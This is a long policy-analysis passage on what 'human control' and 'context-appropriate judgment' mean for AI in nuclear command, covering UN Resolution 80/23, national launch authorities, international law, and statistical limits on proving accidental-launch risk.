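The United States promises human control over nuclear weapons but resists the term for conventional weapons, preferring the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Directive 3000.09. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped draft the directive's 2023 version, has explained that it deliberately avoids the word "loop". Saalman reports his view that the word wrongly suggests someone watches a weapon continuously from launch to impact, which is close to impossible.

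An advisory board to the State Department made a similar argument in October 2023. It urged the United States to resist the term "human control" because the term implies direct supervision "to the point of impact". Armed forces have long lawfully used many precision-guided weapons that have their own guidance systems and operate without such supervision.

Yet US nuclear policy uses both terms that these officials and advisers want to avoid. General Cotton of Strategic Command said in October 2024 that there must always be "a human decision in the loop" and that AI must never make such decisions. A crew cannot steer or recall a ballistic missile once it has left its silo, so "human control" in the nuclear pledges can refer only to whether the weapon is launched.

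There are reasons to treat the two kinds of weapon differently. Armed forces fire conventional weapons thousands of times in a war, on the orders of many people, and some defensive weapons have to react within seconds. In the United States only the president can order a nuclear attack, so a promise that a human will decide hardly constrains the military. Directive 3000.09 requires tests and reviews by senior officials, whereas the nuclear pledge is a single sentence, so the pledge's use of "control" instead of "judgment" is weak evidence that the nuclear standard is stricter.

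In 2023 members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to deny federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapon system that is not under "meaningful human control". Congress later wrote a policy into law that uses the term "positive human actions" instead. Saalman warns that using different terms for nuclear and conventional weapons may complicate rules for weapons that can carry either kind of warhead.

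### The sentence that disappeared in 2023

In February 2023 the United States published a first version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding principles that it hoped other countries would endorse. This version included a sentence on human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. The United States removed that sentence before opening the declaration for endorsement in November.

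Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, said at the launch that consultations with allies had shown that the subject needed "much more discussion". Su and colleagues cite this as the reason for the deletion, but her remark does not show who objected or why. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration. The deletion may have helped, because governments could sign without taking a position on nuclear weapons.

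Non-nuclear states worry that a promise of this kind legitimizes nuclear use as long as humans make the decision. The deleted sentence concerned "sovereign decisions" to use nuclear weapons. A country that has renounced these weapons could, by signing it, appear to accept that other governments have a right to use them and that the main danger is a computer making the choice. People who want to abolish nuclear weapons find nuclear war equally unacceptable whether a president starts it after careful thought or software starts it by mistake.

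The objection is also legal. In the autonomous weapons talks, human control is meant to help armed forces comply with the law of armed conflict. The ICRC considers it "extremely doubtful" that anyone could ever use nuclear weapons in accordance with that law. If the ICRC is right, better control over a nuclear decision could not make the resulting attack lawful. It could prevent an accidental attack, but that is a different purpose from legal compliance.

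Supporters of the pledge can answer that forbidding a machine to order a nuclear attack does not give a human permission to order one. Armies forbid junior officers to launch nuclear weapons on their own authority, and nobody takes that as approval of a launch by their superiors. As long as the weapons exist, it is worth closing off one way a war could start. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, calls the existing commitments "meaningful first steps" but adds that they leave other risks unaddressed. Su and colleagues think clear limits of this kind can build trust between states and help establish norms.

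This seems a good answer to the claim that the pledge logically implies approval. It is a weaker answer to the political worry that governments will present human control as an achievement and feel less pressure to disarm. One remedy is to demand both human control and disarmament in the same text, as non-nuclear states tried to do at the United Nations in 2025.

### Resolution 80/23

Resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is not legally binding. Mexico proposed it in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*), and the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025. The resolution begins by reaffirming that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, and it adds that measures to reduce nuclear risks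 are no substitute for disarmament. Each of its demands about human control applies "pending the total elimination" of the weapons, so a country could vote for human control without seeming to accept that nuclear weapons are permanent.

The Assembly demands that states maintain human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that contain AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies that affirm this principle, put it into practice, and make clear that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It asks states to report on their implementation to relevant forums, voluntarily and without prejudice to their national security. It also calls for work on common understandings and confidence-building measures.

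The first demand goes further than the Biden–Xi statement because it concerns the systems around the decision. A warning computer would need human control and oversight even if a president always made the final choice. The resolution also describes how AI might reduce human control without making the decision itself, by distorting the information leaders receive or leaving them less time to respond. But the Assembly, like the nuclear-armed states before it, did not define "control" or "oversight".

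In the preamble, the Assembly takes note of the Biden–Xi statement and of the promise by Britain and France to keep humans in control of informing and executing decisions, and it encourages other countries to make similar declarations. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and none of the four countries cited voted in favour. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The remaining nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained. The other three opponents were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an analysis from ORF, an Indian think tank.

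Mennesson and Harjani (2026) summarize the reasons the nuclear-armed states gave in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command and control, and China made a similar argument. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan complained that the resolution overlooked risks outside command and control, as well as differences in how nuclear-armed states run their systems and what they disclose about them.

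The complaint about benefits is partly correct. The resolution mentions benefits of AI only for disarmament, such as helping to verify that a country has given up its weapons, and does not mention that AI might reduce false alarms. But its demands would not prevent a country from using AI for that purpose under human oversight, so the omission seems a weak reason to vote against the resolution. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear-armed states wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct.

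India's abstention may have had more to do with its position outside the NPT. In diplomatic usage, "nuclear-weapon states" normally means the five countries the treaty recognizes, and India is not one of them. Ballawar, who used to work with India's foreign ministry, believes India shares the resolution's aim but wants rules that apply equally to everyone and that all sides helped to write. This is Ballawar's interpretation rather than an official explanation of the vote.

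States were less divided over military AI in general. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the First Committee approved both a general resolution on military AI, by 166 votes to 5, and the nuclear one, by 115 to 8, on the same day in November 2025. Most of the difference came from abstentions, with 5 on the general resolution and 44 on the nuclear one.

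### What followed in 2026

The next obvious place to work out what the pledges mean was the 2026 NPT review conference. The United States, Russia and France had all written about human control in their national reports for it, but according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026), the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. As of July, the association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice or enforce it. Resolution 80/23 had placed the subject on the provisional agenda of the General Assembly session that opened in autumn 2026.

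On 4 December 2026, at the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the treaty's 75 parties called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons. The treaty bans nuclear weapons outright, and all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. An Associated Press story in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, reports that the parties warned about AI in early warning systems and in command and control. The same declaration said that states must immediately stop relying on nuclear weapons for their security. The parties have the strongest reasons of any governments to fear legitimizing nuclear use, and they evidently thought they could ask for human control without doing so.

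## Context-appropriate judgment applied to a national leader's decision

### What a commander judges and what a president judges

In the autonomous weapons talks, "judgment" mostly means a commander's or operator's assessment of one particular attack under the law of armed conflict. With the radar-hunting munition, the commander has to decide whether the radars in the search area are military (distinction), whether destroying them is worth the likely harm to technicians and passers-by (proportionality), and whether another hour, place or weapon would spare those people (precaution). The judgment is context-appropriate if someone who knows enough about the weapon and the place answers these questions for that attack.

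A president who has just heard that missiles are on their way must also judge whether the attack is real, whether it came from the country that seems to have launched it, and whether retaliating at once would end the war or make it far worse. If nobody has used nuclear weapons yet, the president has to judge whether a conventional war is going badly enough to use them first. Russia's nuclear doctrine, updated in November 2024, depends on judgments of this kind, including, as Su and colleagues note, how critical a threat an enemy's conventional weapons pose. No sensor can measure that, and two sensible leaders with the same reports could disagree about it.

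Much of the legal assessment has already happened by the time a president decides. In the United States, Strategic Command and other major commands nominate and vet the targets, and the secretary of defense approves the plans. Planners therefore apply distinction and proportionality, possibly long before any war, and a president who picks one of their options adopts their conclusions. This resembles the American position on autonomous weapons, that judgment before launch can be enough. But a commander's staff can check an autonomous weapon's search area on the morning of the attack, whereas a nuclear war plan may be years old, and refugees may have moved near one of its targets since anyone last estimated the casualties.

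"Proportionality" has a second meaning, which matters more to a president than to a commander. Crawford (2026), in *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct for Nuclear Command*, explains that a state acting in self-defence may use only the force necessary and proportionate to repel the attack. A commander must weigh the civilian harm from one strike against its military value, while the rule on self-defence applies to the response as a whole. Suppose an enemy fires one warhead at a naval base, and the smallest plan available sends 50 warheads against remote missile silos. Each of the 50 strikes might pass the commander's test, yet the whole response could still be disproportionate. Only the president, or whoever else chooses the plan, can make that second judgment.

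To make a context-appropriate judgment, the president needs information that other people and machines have gathered. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines a fully automated chain from satellite and radar data to a confident recommendation to the national leader. A human would still be in the loop but would know only what the system reported. For this reason, Lin prefers phrases such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" or "meaningful human control", which at least make people ask what the human is there to do.

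Lin answers in part that humans bring wisdom, compassion and mercy to the decision. A leader might be convinced that retaliation was lawful and still refuse to kill millions of people when doing so could no longer save anyone. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution limit how a state may attack, but they do not help a leader decide whether to forgo a permitted attack. That may be the most important judgment in a nuclear war, and the conventional framework addresses it only in passing references to ethics.

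### Who "the human" is

In the United States, the human who decides whether to use nuclear weapons is the president. The Congressional Research Service derives this power from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* attributes it largely to policy tradition, which the National Security Council first put in writing in 1948. If the power rests mainly on tradition, it should be easier to change than if it comes from the Constitution.

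General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior military officer, described the advisers' role in a 2021 memorandum to Congress. He was in the "chain of communication" for a nuclear launch but not the chain of command, and would help authenticate the order and make sure the president was "fully informed". Officials have given different accounts of the defense secretary's role. William Perry, a former secretary, has said that the secretary is "not necessarily in that loop".

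In India, the "human" in "meaningful human control" is officially a group, the political council of the Nuclear Command Authority. The Prime Minister's Office (2003) called it "the sole body which can authorize the use of nuclear weapons". But India's 2017 military doctrine, quoted in *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), adds that the final decision "rests solely with the prime minister". The paper also cites the political scientist Vipin Narang, who suggests that the prime minister may be unable to release the weapons without the national security adviser, who links the prime minister to the forces.

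So when India promises human control, "human" could mean a committee of ministers, the prime minister alone, or the prime minister and an unelected adviser. Outsiders cannot determine which. Ramana and Borja (2020) describe a long history of secrecy about India's nuclear command and a rivalry over it between civilian authorities and the military.

Pakistan comes closest to a real collective decision, at least on paper. The prime minister chairs the National Command Authority committee that decides on nuclear use. Lewis and Tertrais report that the committee aims for consensus but can decide by majority. In 2019 it had five civilian members and four military ones, plus the general who ran the nuclear forces' planning staff. Lewis and Tertrais call this a military majority, although by their own count each side had five members. They conclude that the military would decide in practice, which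 is still plausible given the army's power in Pakistani politics. A 2010 law also lets the prime minister delegate powers to two senior officers, who may pass them on to any employee of the authority, so the human in "meaningful human control" could be quite junior.

The following account of the other six nuclear-armed states comes from Lewis and Tertrais (2019), and much of it rests on incomplete or older sources.

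| State | Who can order nuclear use | Who else may take part | Known arrangements if leaders cannot act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | President | Defence minister and chief of the General Staff, who help prepare the authorization | Duty officers could launch through a last-resort system, Perimetr, if the leadership had activated it |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | One military and one civilian official, who authenticate the order | Secret deputies, and letters of instruction to submarine captains |
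| France | President | The president's chief military aide, who probably authenticates the order | A secret line of succession |
| China | Central Military Commission, in practice probably Xi Jinping alone | Possibly the Communist Party's top leaders | None known |
| Israel | Prime minister | Probably the defence minister | An acting prime minister |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | Possibly senior officers | None known |

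Lewis and Tertrais think parliamentary systems are in practice more collective than presidential ones, even where the law names a single person. The Nautilus Institute has published a more sceptical assessment, that authority appears to rest with a single head of state in practically every nuclear-armed country. The two accounts differ mainly on whether a prime minister would let colleagues influence the decision, and no country has ever had to test this.

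The British letters are a hard case for any theory of judgment. Each prime minister writes one to the captain of each missile submarine, to be opened if an attack has destroyed the government. Past options have included retaliating, not retaliating, joining an ally's command, and making "the most reasonable choice". If the letter orders retaliation, the prime minister made that judgment perhaps years earlier, knowing nothing about the war. If it leaves the choice to the captain, a naval officer decides for a country that may no longer have a government. Both arrangements keep a human in control, but it is doubtful whether the second is the "human political control" that Britain has promised.

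### Whether the law can support human control

Human control can help armed forces fight lawfully only if some attacks are lawful, so that a person can use judgment to tell them from unlawful ones. The Red Cross doubts that any nuclear attack could be lawful.

In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. But the judges could not decide whether it would be unlawful in an "extreme circumstance of self-defence" that threatened "the very survival of a State". Crawford infers that customary law probably does not prohibit nuclear use in such a case. This goes somewhat further than the court, which left the question open.

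The United States maintains that its plans comply with international law. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officers who doubted an order would ask whether it met the requirements of necessity, proportionality and distinction. The American position is strongest for a case such as a small warhead used against a warship in the middle of an ocean, and weakest for a large one aimed at a bunker under a capital city. Even the attack on the warship raises legal problems, because fallout might drift over countries outside the war, and Crawford writes that the attacker must take all feasible measures to prevent such harm. But if the American view is right about the warship, human judgment serves to separate lawful attacks from unlawful ones, as it does in the conventional framework.

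Su and colleagues at SIPRI take a view closer to that of the Red Cross. Several proposals for governing military AI set a red line at breaches of the law of armed conflict. Su and colleagues write that such red lines "might be redundant" in the nuclear field, because it is hard to imagine any use of nuclear weapons that would comply with international law. They also cite legal experts who argue that even a theoretical exception would involve human rights violations that people could take to court.

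Engineers and commanders can apply the rule "make no unlawful attacks" to a drone because it forbids some strikes and permits others. If the law forbids practically every nuclear attack, the designer of a missile-warning program cannot use the same rule to decide how much AI is too much. Su and colleagues suggest setting red lines on the degree of AI integration instead, for example where it could encourage escalation.

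The case for human control of nuclear weapons could rest on another part of international law, which does not require governments to settle this dispute first. A state may use force in self-defence only in response to an armed attack, so a leader's decision to launch because of a false alarm would be very hard to justify, whatever the target. Crawford also argues that states' general duty to avoid harming other countries implies a duty to reduce the risk of accidental launches, and perhaps to warn a country if a missile is heading towards it by mistake. Both the Red Cross and the Pentagon could probably accept this reasoning.

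This legal basis is narrower than the conventional one. It supports careful checks on warnings and on the authenticity of orders, but it does little to restrain a well-informed leader who deliberately uses nuclear weapons first. In that case, the court's opinion makes the leader's own judgment legally important, because deciding whether a state's survival is at stake requires a view of the whole war that an operator or planner doesn't have.

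### Two readings of "context-appropriate"

"Context-appropriate" could mean that each government decides for itself what suits its circumstances, as Russia wants for autonomous weapons. A nuclear-armed government could then argue that it must be ready for a surprise attack, that such an attack would leave only minutes to decide, and that the context therefore allows no more than one leader's judgment after a short briefing.

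Under this reading, a government could lower the standard by making its own situation worse. If it keeps vulnerable missiles ready to fire on warning, its leader will have less time to decide, so less judgment will count as appropriate. Outsiders also could not check a government's claim to meet the standard, because most of the procedures are secret.

Under the other reading of context, greater danger calls for tighter control. The radar-hunting munition needed stricter limits over a busy port than over an empty desert. By the same reasoning, a ballistic missile that can destroy a city, and that nobody can call back, needs very tight control. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, made a similar argument in December 2024. He said that nuclear weapons need "constant human attention" because of their "colossal power", and called it "currently impractical" to replace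 the human who decides on their use. The word "currently" suggests that his view is partly about today's technology.

The strict reading fits the conventional framework better, because in that framework context can change the form control takes but cannot excuse a government from its legal duties. But governments disagree about what those duties are for nuclear weapons. Without an agreed minimum, a government can easily defend the lenient reading, and most nuclear-armed states will probably prefer it.

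A strict standard can allow different procedures in different situations. Lewis and Tertrais question whether it makes sense to decide the same way in all circumstances. They argue that most countries are extraordinarily unlikely to face a surprise attack that would destroy all their nuclear forces. They suggest that a deliberative process like the one India and Pakistan are supposed to have might suit every nuclear-armed state.

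Some members of the US Congress distinguish between a president under nuclear attack, who has no time to consult, and one considering using nuclear weapons first, who may have days. One recent bill would direct the secretary of defense to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order if Congress has not declared war. Crawford would go further and require at least two authorized people to agree to any launch, in attack or defence.

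The usual objection to requiring two people to agree on retaliation is that an enemy might take the threat less seriously, since the two might disagree or one might be dead. Lewis and Tertrais see little evidence that adversaries find collective systems less credible. That is reassuring but hardly conclusive, because nobody has tested such a system. The objection is also much weaker against requiring a second vote for first use, when there is time to replace someone who is missing.

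More basically, a second vote does not provide an independent source of information, which is what Lin's imaginary leader lacked. If ten ministers read the same mistaken assessment, they know no more about the attack than one president would. They may still notice a political mistake or object on moral grounds, and one of them can say no to an impulsive leader.

### Who could hold a leader responsible

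One worry about autonomous weapons is that nobody will answer for an unlawful attack because so many people contributed to it. If a president has sole authority to use nuclear weapons, everyone would know who gave the order, but a president who launched after a false alarm could still blame the software, the officers who believed it, or both. A council spreads responsibility further. Lewis and Tertrais expect that Pakistan's generals would want civilians to share responsibility for a decision to use nuclear weapons.

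In principle, the law provides many ways to hold states and individuals responsible. Crawford explains that a state that breaks international law must stop and make reparation. Both superiors who order crimes and those who carry them out could face charges of war crimes, crimes against humanity or even genocide.

Finding a court to try a leader would be harder. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only Britain and France belong to the International Criminal Court. The UN Security Council can refer other countries' leaders to it, but five of the nine can veto a referral. A leader's own parliament or courts might act if they survived the war. The prospect of a trial is also unlikely to influence a leader who believes that the capital will be destroyed in 20 minutes.

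The last people who could stop an unlawful order are those who receive it. Crawford points out that they must disobey it if it is manifestly unlawful. Yet the Congressional Research Service expects senior officers' legal doubts to lead to consultations and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Further down the chain, a US missile crew receives a coded message, reportedly about 150 characters long, containing the plan, the timing and the codes for unlocking the weapons. The crew can check that the order is genuine, but has almost no way to judge whether it is proportionate.

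American submarine captains are reportedly supposed to contact their superiors if they receive a launch order that seems out of place. This could stop an attack that a president ordered unexpectedly in peacetime. It would help much less in a serious crisis, when a launch order would not seem strange and people would be more likely to believe a false alarm.

It is more realistic to hold people responsible for preparing the decision well. The ethics committee of the French defence ministry has called for clear chains of responsibility for command, control and execution, whatever tasks AI performs. A government could name the officials who approve the warning software, vet the targets and review the war plans for legality, and a parliament could question them after an exercise or a false alarm. France already has a nuclear-weapons inspector, a general who makes sure that the procedures for political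 control work. Because the inspector reports directly to the president, who gives the order, the post is more useful for supervising others than for supervising the president.

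## Predictability when the event almost never happens

The autonomous weapons talks spent so much time on predictability partly because it is hard to hold people responsible for results they could not foresee. Armed forces learn what a conventional weapon will do mostly by trying it out. Nobody can try out a nuclear war, and no government has used a nuclear weapon against an enemy since 1945.

### Three meanings of the word

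Delegates in the talks use "predictability" to refer to what a weapon does, the effects that follow, and whether its user understands both. The ICRC (2026) includes all three when it asks states to prohibit weapons "whose functioning and effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained".

A weapon can function predictably and still have unpredictable effects. The radar-hunting munition functions predictably if it attacks radars whose signals match its library and ignores all others, but the commander may not foresee the effects of a strike, because the radar might share a generator with a hospital. A commander who does not know that the library is three years out of date will misjudge both what the munition will attack and what effects will follow, even if it works exactly as its engineers intended.

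Successive drafts applied the word "predictable" to different things. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked to restore wording that required a weapon's effects to be predictable to the people responsible for using it. The July 2026 draft, as the ICRC describes it, instead applied the word to the weapon's functions and dealt with effects in a separate paragraph.

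Some governments doubted that "predictable" belonged in a legal text. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Britain said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. A delegate from Utrecht University agreed that predictability is not a separate rule, but argued that attackers cannot take precautions or weigh civilian harm unless they can foresee what an attack will do. If the delegate is right, existing law still requires commanders to foresee an attack's effects, even though negotiators deleted "predictable and reliable" from the report two days later.

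The chair also softened the requirement on understanding. The new draft required only that people *can* understand a weapon, because it is difficult to guarantee that somebody does, as the chair explained on 3 September in another United Nations transcript. The difference is large for a nuclear decision, since the engineers who built a warning system may understand it thoroughly while the president who has to act on its output may have had one briefing about it.

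Nuclear missiles and warheads are fairly predictable machines. Governments have test-flown the missiles and set off more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions, so specialists know a great deal about blast and heat. They know much less about whether warning software will mistake something harmless for an attack during a crisis, or whether an enemy hit by one warhead would answer with one or with hundreds. Governments deliberately leave it unclear how they would respond. SIPRI notes that nuclear-armed states keep their red lines vague to preserve their freedom of action, and that AI decision-support software might handle this ambiguity poorly.

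In *Strategic Technologies*, Borrie (2023) argues that efforts to reduce nuclear risk should aim to improve "strategic predictability" among nuclear-armed states. This kind of predictability is a property of governments and their relations, so it cannot be measured on a test range.

### How a conventional weapon earns confidence

Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states should test autonomous weapons and review them again after any change that significantly affects how they find and attack targets. Delegates argued over how varied the tests must be. When the word "variable" was removed from the description of the test environments, the Utrecht delegate objected that a state could then test a weapon in a few convenient settings and use it in others.

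Suppose an army flies the radar-hunting munition 300 times over a range with both military and civilian radars, and it targets a civilian radar 12 times, an error rate of 4 per cent. The engineers find that one model of weather radar caused most of the errors. They correct the signal library and fly another 300 missions without an error.

After 300 clean flights in a row, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is now below about 1 per cent, but they can't say that it is zero. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of such a run would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. If *p* is the chance of failure in each trial, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when *p* is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

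The first 300 flights are now weak evidence of how the munition will behave, because the corrected version is in effect a new weapon. This is why the draft calls for another review after a modification. But flights are cheap enough to repeat, and use in war adds many more trials, some against equipment the testers did not anticipate. After each attack, someone can usually find out whether the target was a military radar. Lin thinks AI is less risky in applications like this, where people can compare its output with a known truth, and riskier where it has to judge something like an adversary's intent.

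### Why nuclear crises supply so little data

The world has had few nuclear crises, and SIPRI warns that having so few examples makes errors and unpredictable results more likely if states use advanced AI to support nuclear decisions. The problem is worse because past crises resemble future ones only loosely. The 1962 crisis over Cuba was between two superpowers, but one today could involve the United States, Russia and China at once, and there is no historical record of how three such powers behave in a crisis.

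Governments hold classified data that could help, including exercise records and details of their own forces. But few people can see such data, even inside a government, so few could check what a model had learned from them. The restricted access would also make it hard to say who was answerable for a decision based on the model's advice.

Simulation does not make up for the lack of real cases, because someone has to decide in advance how likely the simulated enemy is to fire back after, for example, losing an airfield. If the designer assumes that enemies back down nine times out of ten, a million simulated crises will reproduce that figure precisely but provide no evidence that it is true. SIPRI describes a related risk in AI wargaming, which it calls mirroring, where the system repeats what people already know and offers no new insight.

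The rule of three also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the system will meet, which an intelligent enemy will try to prevent. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, describe "adversarial examples", inputs that an attacker designs so that a trained model reliably gives the wrong answer. They imagine a country that obtains a copy of a rival's software and feeds it many inputs until it finds a weakness. An error that turned up once in a million random tests could then happen whenever the attacker wanted. An enemy planning a first strike would probably use such a trick to hide real missiles rather than to fake an attack, but the test record would be misleading in either case.

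Conventional opponents adapt as well. Radar crews can change their signals, which will lower the munition's hit rate. The army notices within days or weeks and updates the library, after wasting some munitions. But a government might discover a weakness in its nuclear warning system only when it is deciding whether to launch.

Nuclear-armed states could keep using rule-based software, and some experts whom SIPRI cites expect them to because the consequences of failure would be so severe. That makes the software more predictable in the first sense, but engineers still cannot know which inputs a crisis will produce or how a frightened leader will respond to the software's output.

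### What 66 years without a mistaken launch can prove

The strongest evidence that nuclear command systems are safe is that no country has launched nuclear missiles because of a false alarm. The United States began operating missile-warning radars around 1960, about 66 years ago. If each year counts as one trial, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the annual risk of 3/66, or about 4.5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

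This is a weak result, because a risk of 4.5 per cent a year would mean a mistaken launch about every 22 years on average. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, which most people would find appalling, the chance of 66 years without a mistaken launch would still be slightly better than even. If the risk were one in ten million a year, the same record would be almost certain. People who believe the system is extremely safe and people who believe the world has been lucky can therefore both cite this record.

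Counting days instead of years does not lower the upper limit on the yearly risk. About 24,000 days have passed without a mistaken launch, so the limit is about 0.0125 per cent a day, or the same 4.5 per cent over 365 days.

The calculation also assumes that the risk is constant, which it surely is not. Satellites have been added to the radars, computers have changed several times, and relations between the nuclear powers have improved and deteriorated. If the risk varies, the limit of 4.5 per cent applies roughly to the average over the whole period. In an extreme case, if nearly all the danger fell in three years of severe crisis, the clean record would be compatible with a risk of up to 63 per cent in each of those years, and the average would be of very little use in estimating the risk in the next crisis.

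New software makes this worse, because if a government installs an AI model that changes how officers assess an alert, the years before the change are evidence about a different system. Suppose the new model has been in use for two years without the event. The rule of three is unreliable for so few years, but the exact formula would exclude only annual risks above 78 per cent.

The other assumption is that what happens in one year does not affect the next. But a crisis can last from one year into the next, and an undetected software fault can persist for a decade, so 66 years may contain far fewer than 66 independent trials. A large nuclear war might also have left few people to examine the record, in which case those who do examine it were likely to find no such war, whatever the risk had been. Philosophers disagree about how much to correct for this.

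False alarms are more common than wars, but counting them does not by itself lower the upper limit on the annual risk of a mistaken launch. Suppose there had been ten serious false alarms in the 66 years, and people had kept all ten from leading to a launch. The annual risk is the number of alarms per year multiplied by the chance that an alarm leads to a launch. The first figure is 10/66, and by the rule of three, the second could be as high as 3/10. Their product is 3/66, the same limit as before, because the number of alarms cancels out.

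Near misses make very optimistic estimates harder to believe. With ten serious alarms in 66 years, an annual risk of one in ten million would require people to stop all but about one in 1.5 million such alarms. Near misses also reveal particular faults that engineers can fix, much as the test flights revealed the problem with weather radars. Analysts have used near misses to estimate the overall danger. Avin and Amadae cite one such estimate, a 2013 study by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, but note that the likelihood of nuclear war remains significantly uncertain.

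### A ceiling on the risk of accidental launch

UNIDIR researchers have long complained that calls for "appropriate" predictability leave the threshold undefined. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* observes that nobody had made clear how to measure or enforce one. Saltini and Pan's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (War on the Rocks, 6 December 2024) proposes a numerical threshold. Nuclear-armed states would agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, for example one in ten million per year, and would have to configure their command systems to stay below it.

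The proposal is a criticism of the pledges of human control, which require a person at a certain point in the system but do not specify how safe the system has to be. Saltini and Pan think this can create a false sense of security, because a person in the loop can still pass on an error.

Saltini and Pan take their model from the regulation of nuclear power stations. American regulators at first required safety features, such as backup equipment, without calculating how likely each kind of accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 began to calculate those probabilities, and regulators did more of this after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. By 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark was that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation. They repeat the commission's illustration of the approach, in which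 a regulator requires a skydiver's parachute to open above 5,000 feet but does not care whether a ripcord or an automatic device opens it.

This flexibility is attractive for nuclear weapons because the countries that have them run their forces differently. China and the United States could use different software and procedures and still accept the same limit. The limit would also apply to a command system without any AI.

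To estimate the risk, analysts draw an event tree. It starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, which either works or fails. Saltini and Pan give the example of an AI system that "hallucinates" a threat, meaning it reports one that isn't there. Other systems may correct the error automatically, or officers may catch it by checking the original sensor data. If both fail, someone prepares strike recommendations based on the false report.

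The following table uses invented figures to show what a government would have to demonstrate. Its third column applies the rule of three to each step.

| Step | Assumed frequency or chance | Clean record needed to support it | Possible source of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reports an attack that is not happening | Once in 10 years | 30 years | Logs from normal operation |
| Other sensors and software fail to correct it | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 trials | False signals that testers insert |
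| Officers fail to reject it | 1 in 100 | 300 trials | Exercises |
| The leader orders a launch | 1 in 10 | 30 trials | Exercises, if the leader attends |

Multiplying the four figures gives one in ten million per year, which equals the proposed ceiling. But the ceiling covers all possible causes of an accidental launch combined. If there were five separate causes, each as likely as this one, the total would be five times too high, and the government would have to remove some of the AI or strengthen the safeguards.

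### Whether testing the parts is enough

No government could confirm such a ceiling by waiting, because by the rule of three it would need 30 million years without an accidental launch. Confirming the reactor benchmark the same way would take three million reactor-years, which the world's roughly 440 reactors would need almost 7,000 years to accumulate.

Supporters of the approach can reply that regulators assess risk without waiting for an accident. They test pumps, valves and backup generators thousands of times and calculate the risk to the whole plant from the results. Governments could do the same with parts of a nuclear command system. They can test warning satellites on real rockets, for instance, because countries launch hundreds of them into space or on test flights every year and analysts soon know what each one was. If a system correctly reported 300 launches in a row, analysts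 could conclude that it misses fewer than about 1 per cent of launches of that kind.

This is a good answer for sensors, communication links and much of the software. It becomes less convincing further down the table. Officers can take part in 300 exercises, but they usually know an exercise is not real, and they may be more willing to reject an alarm when no cities are at stake. No president is likely to take part in 30 realistic drills, and the next president might react differently anyway. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods capture human behaviour, organizations and safety culture poorly. This is one reason reactor regulators still require several layers of protection as well as a risk calculation.

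Multiplication also works only if each probability is conditional on the earlier failures. Suppose the officers see a display produced by the same software that failed to correct the error. They might then accept the false report half the time instead of once in a hundred. The result rises from one in ten million to one in 200,000, fifty times the ceiling, although every component still performs as it did when tested separately. Testing the officers and the software together would expose some of these connections, but only those that the testers thought of.

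Tests also predict the failures of pumps and valves better than those of computer systems that adversaries study for weaknesses. Sabotage aside, a valve that fails once in a thousand tests will probably fail about that often in an accident. An event tree can include a branch for a cyberattack, but the attack's probability depends on what an adversary has secretly discovered. Avin and Amadae conclude that engineers can give strong guarantees for some narrow parts of a computer system, but not for the whole network of computers and people behind a country's nuclear forces.

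The "always" half of the always/never requirement creates another difficulty. A warning system that never reported an attack would meet the ceiling, because it would never cause a launch on a false alarm, but no nuclear-armed government would accept it. The government would also want a limit on missed attacks, and making a detector less likely to miss an attack usually makes it more likely to give a false alarm. A ceiling that covers only accidental launches therefore leaves out the reason designers accept some false alarms.

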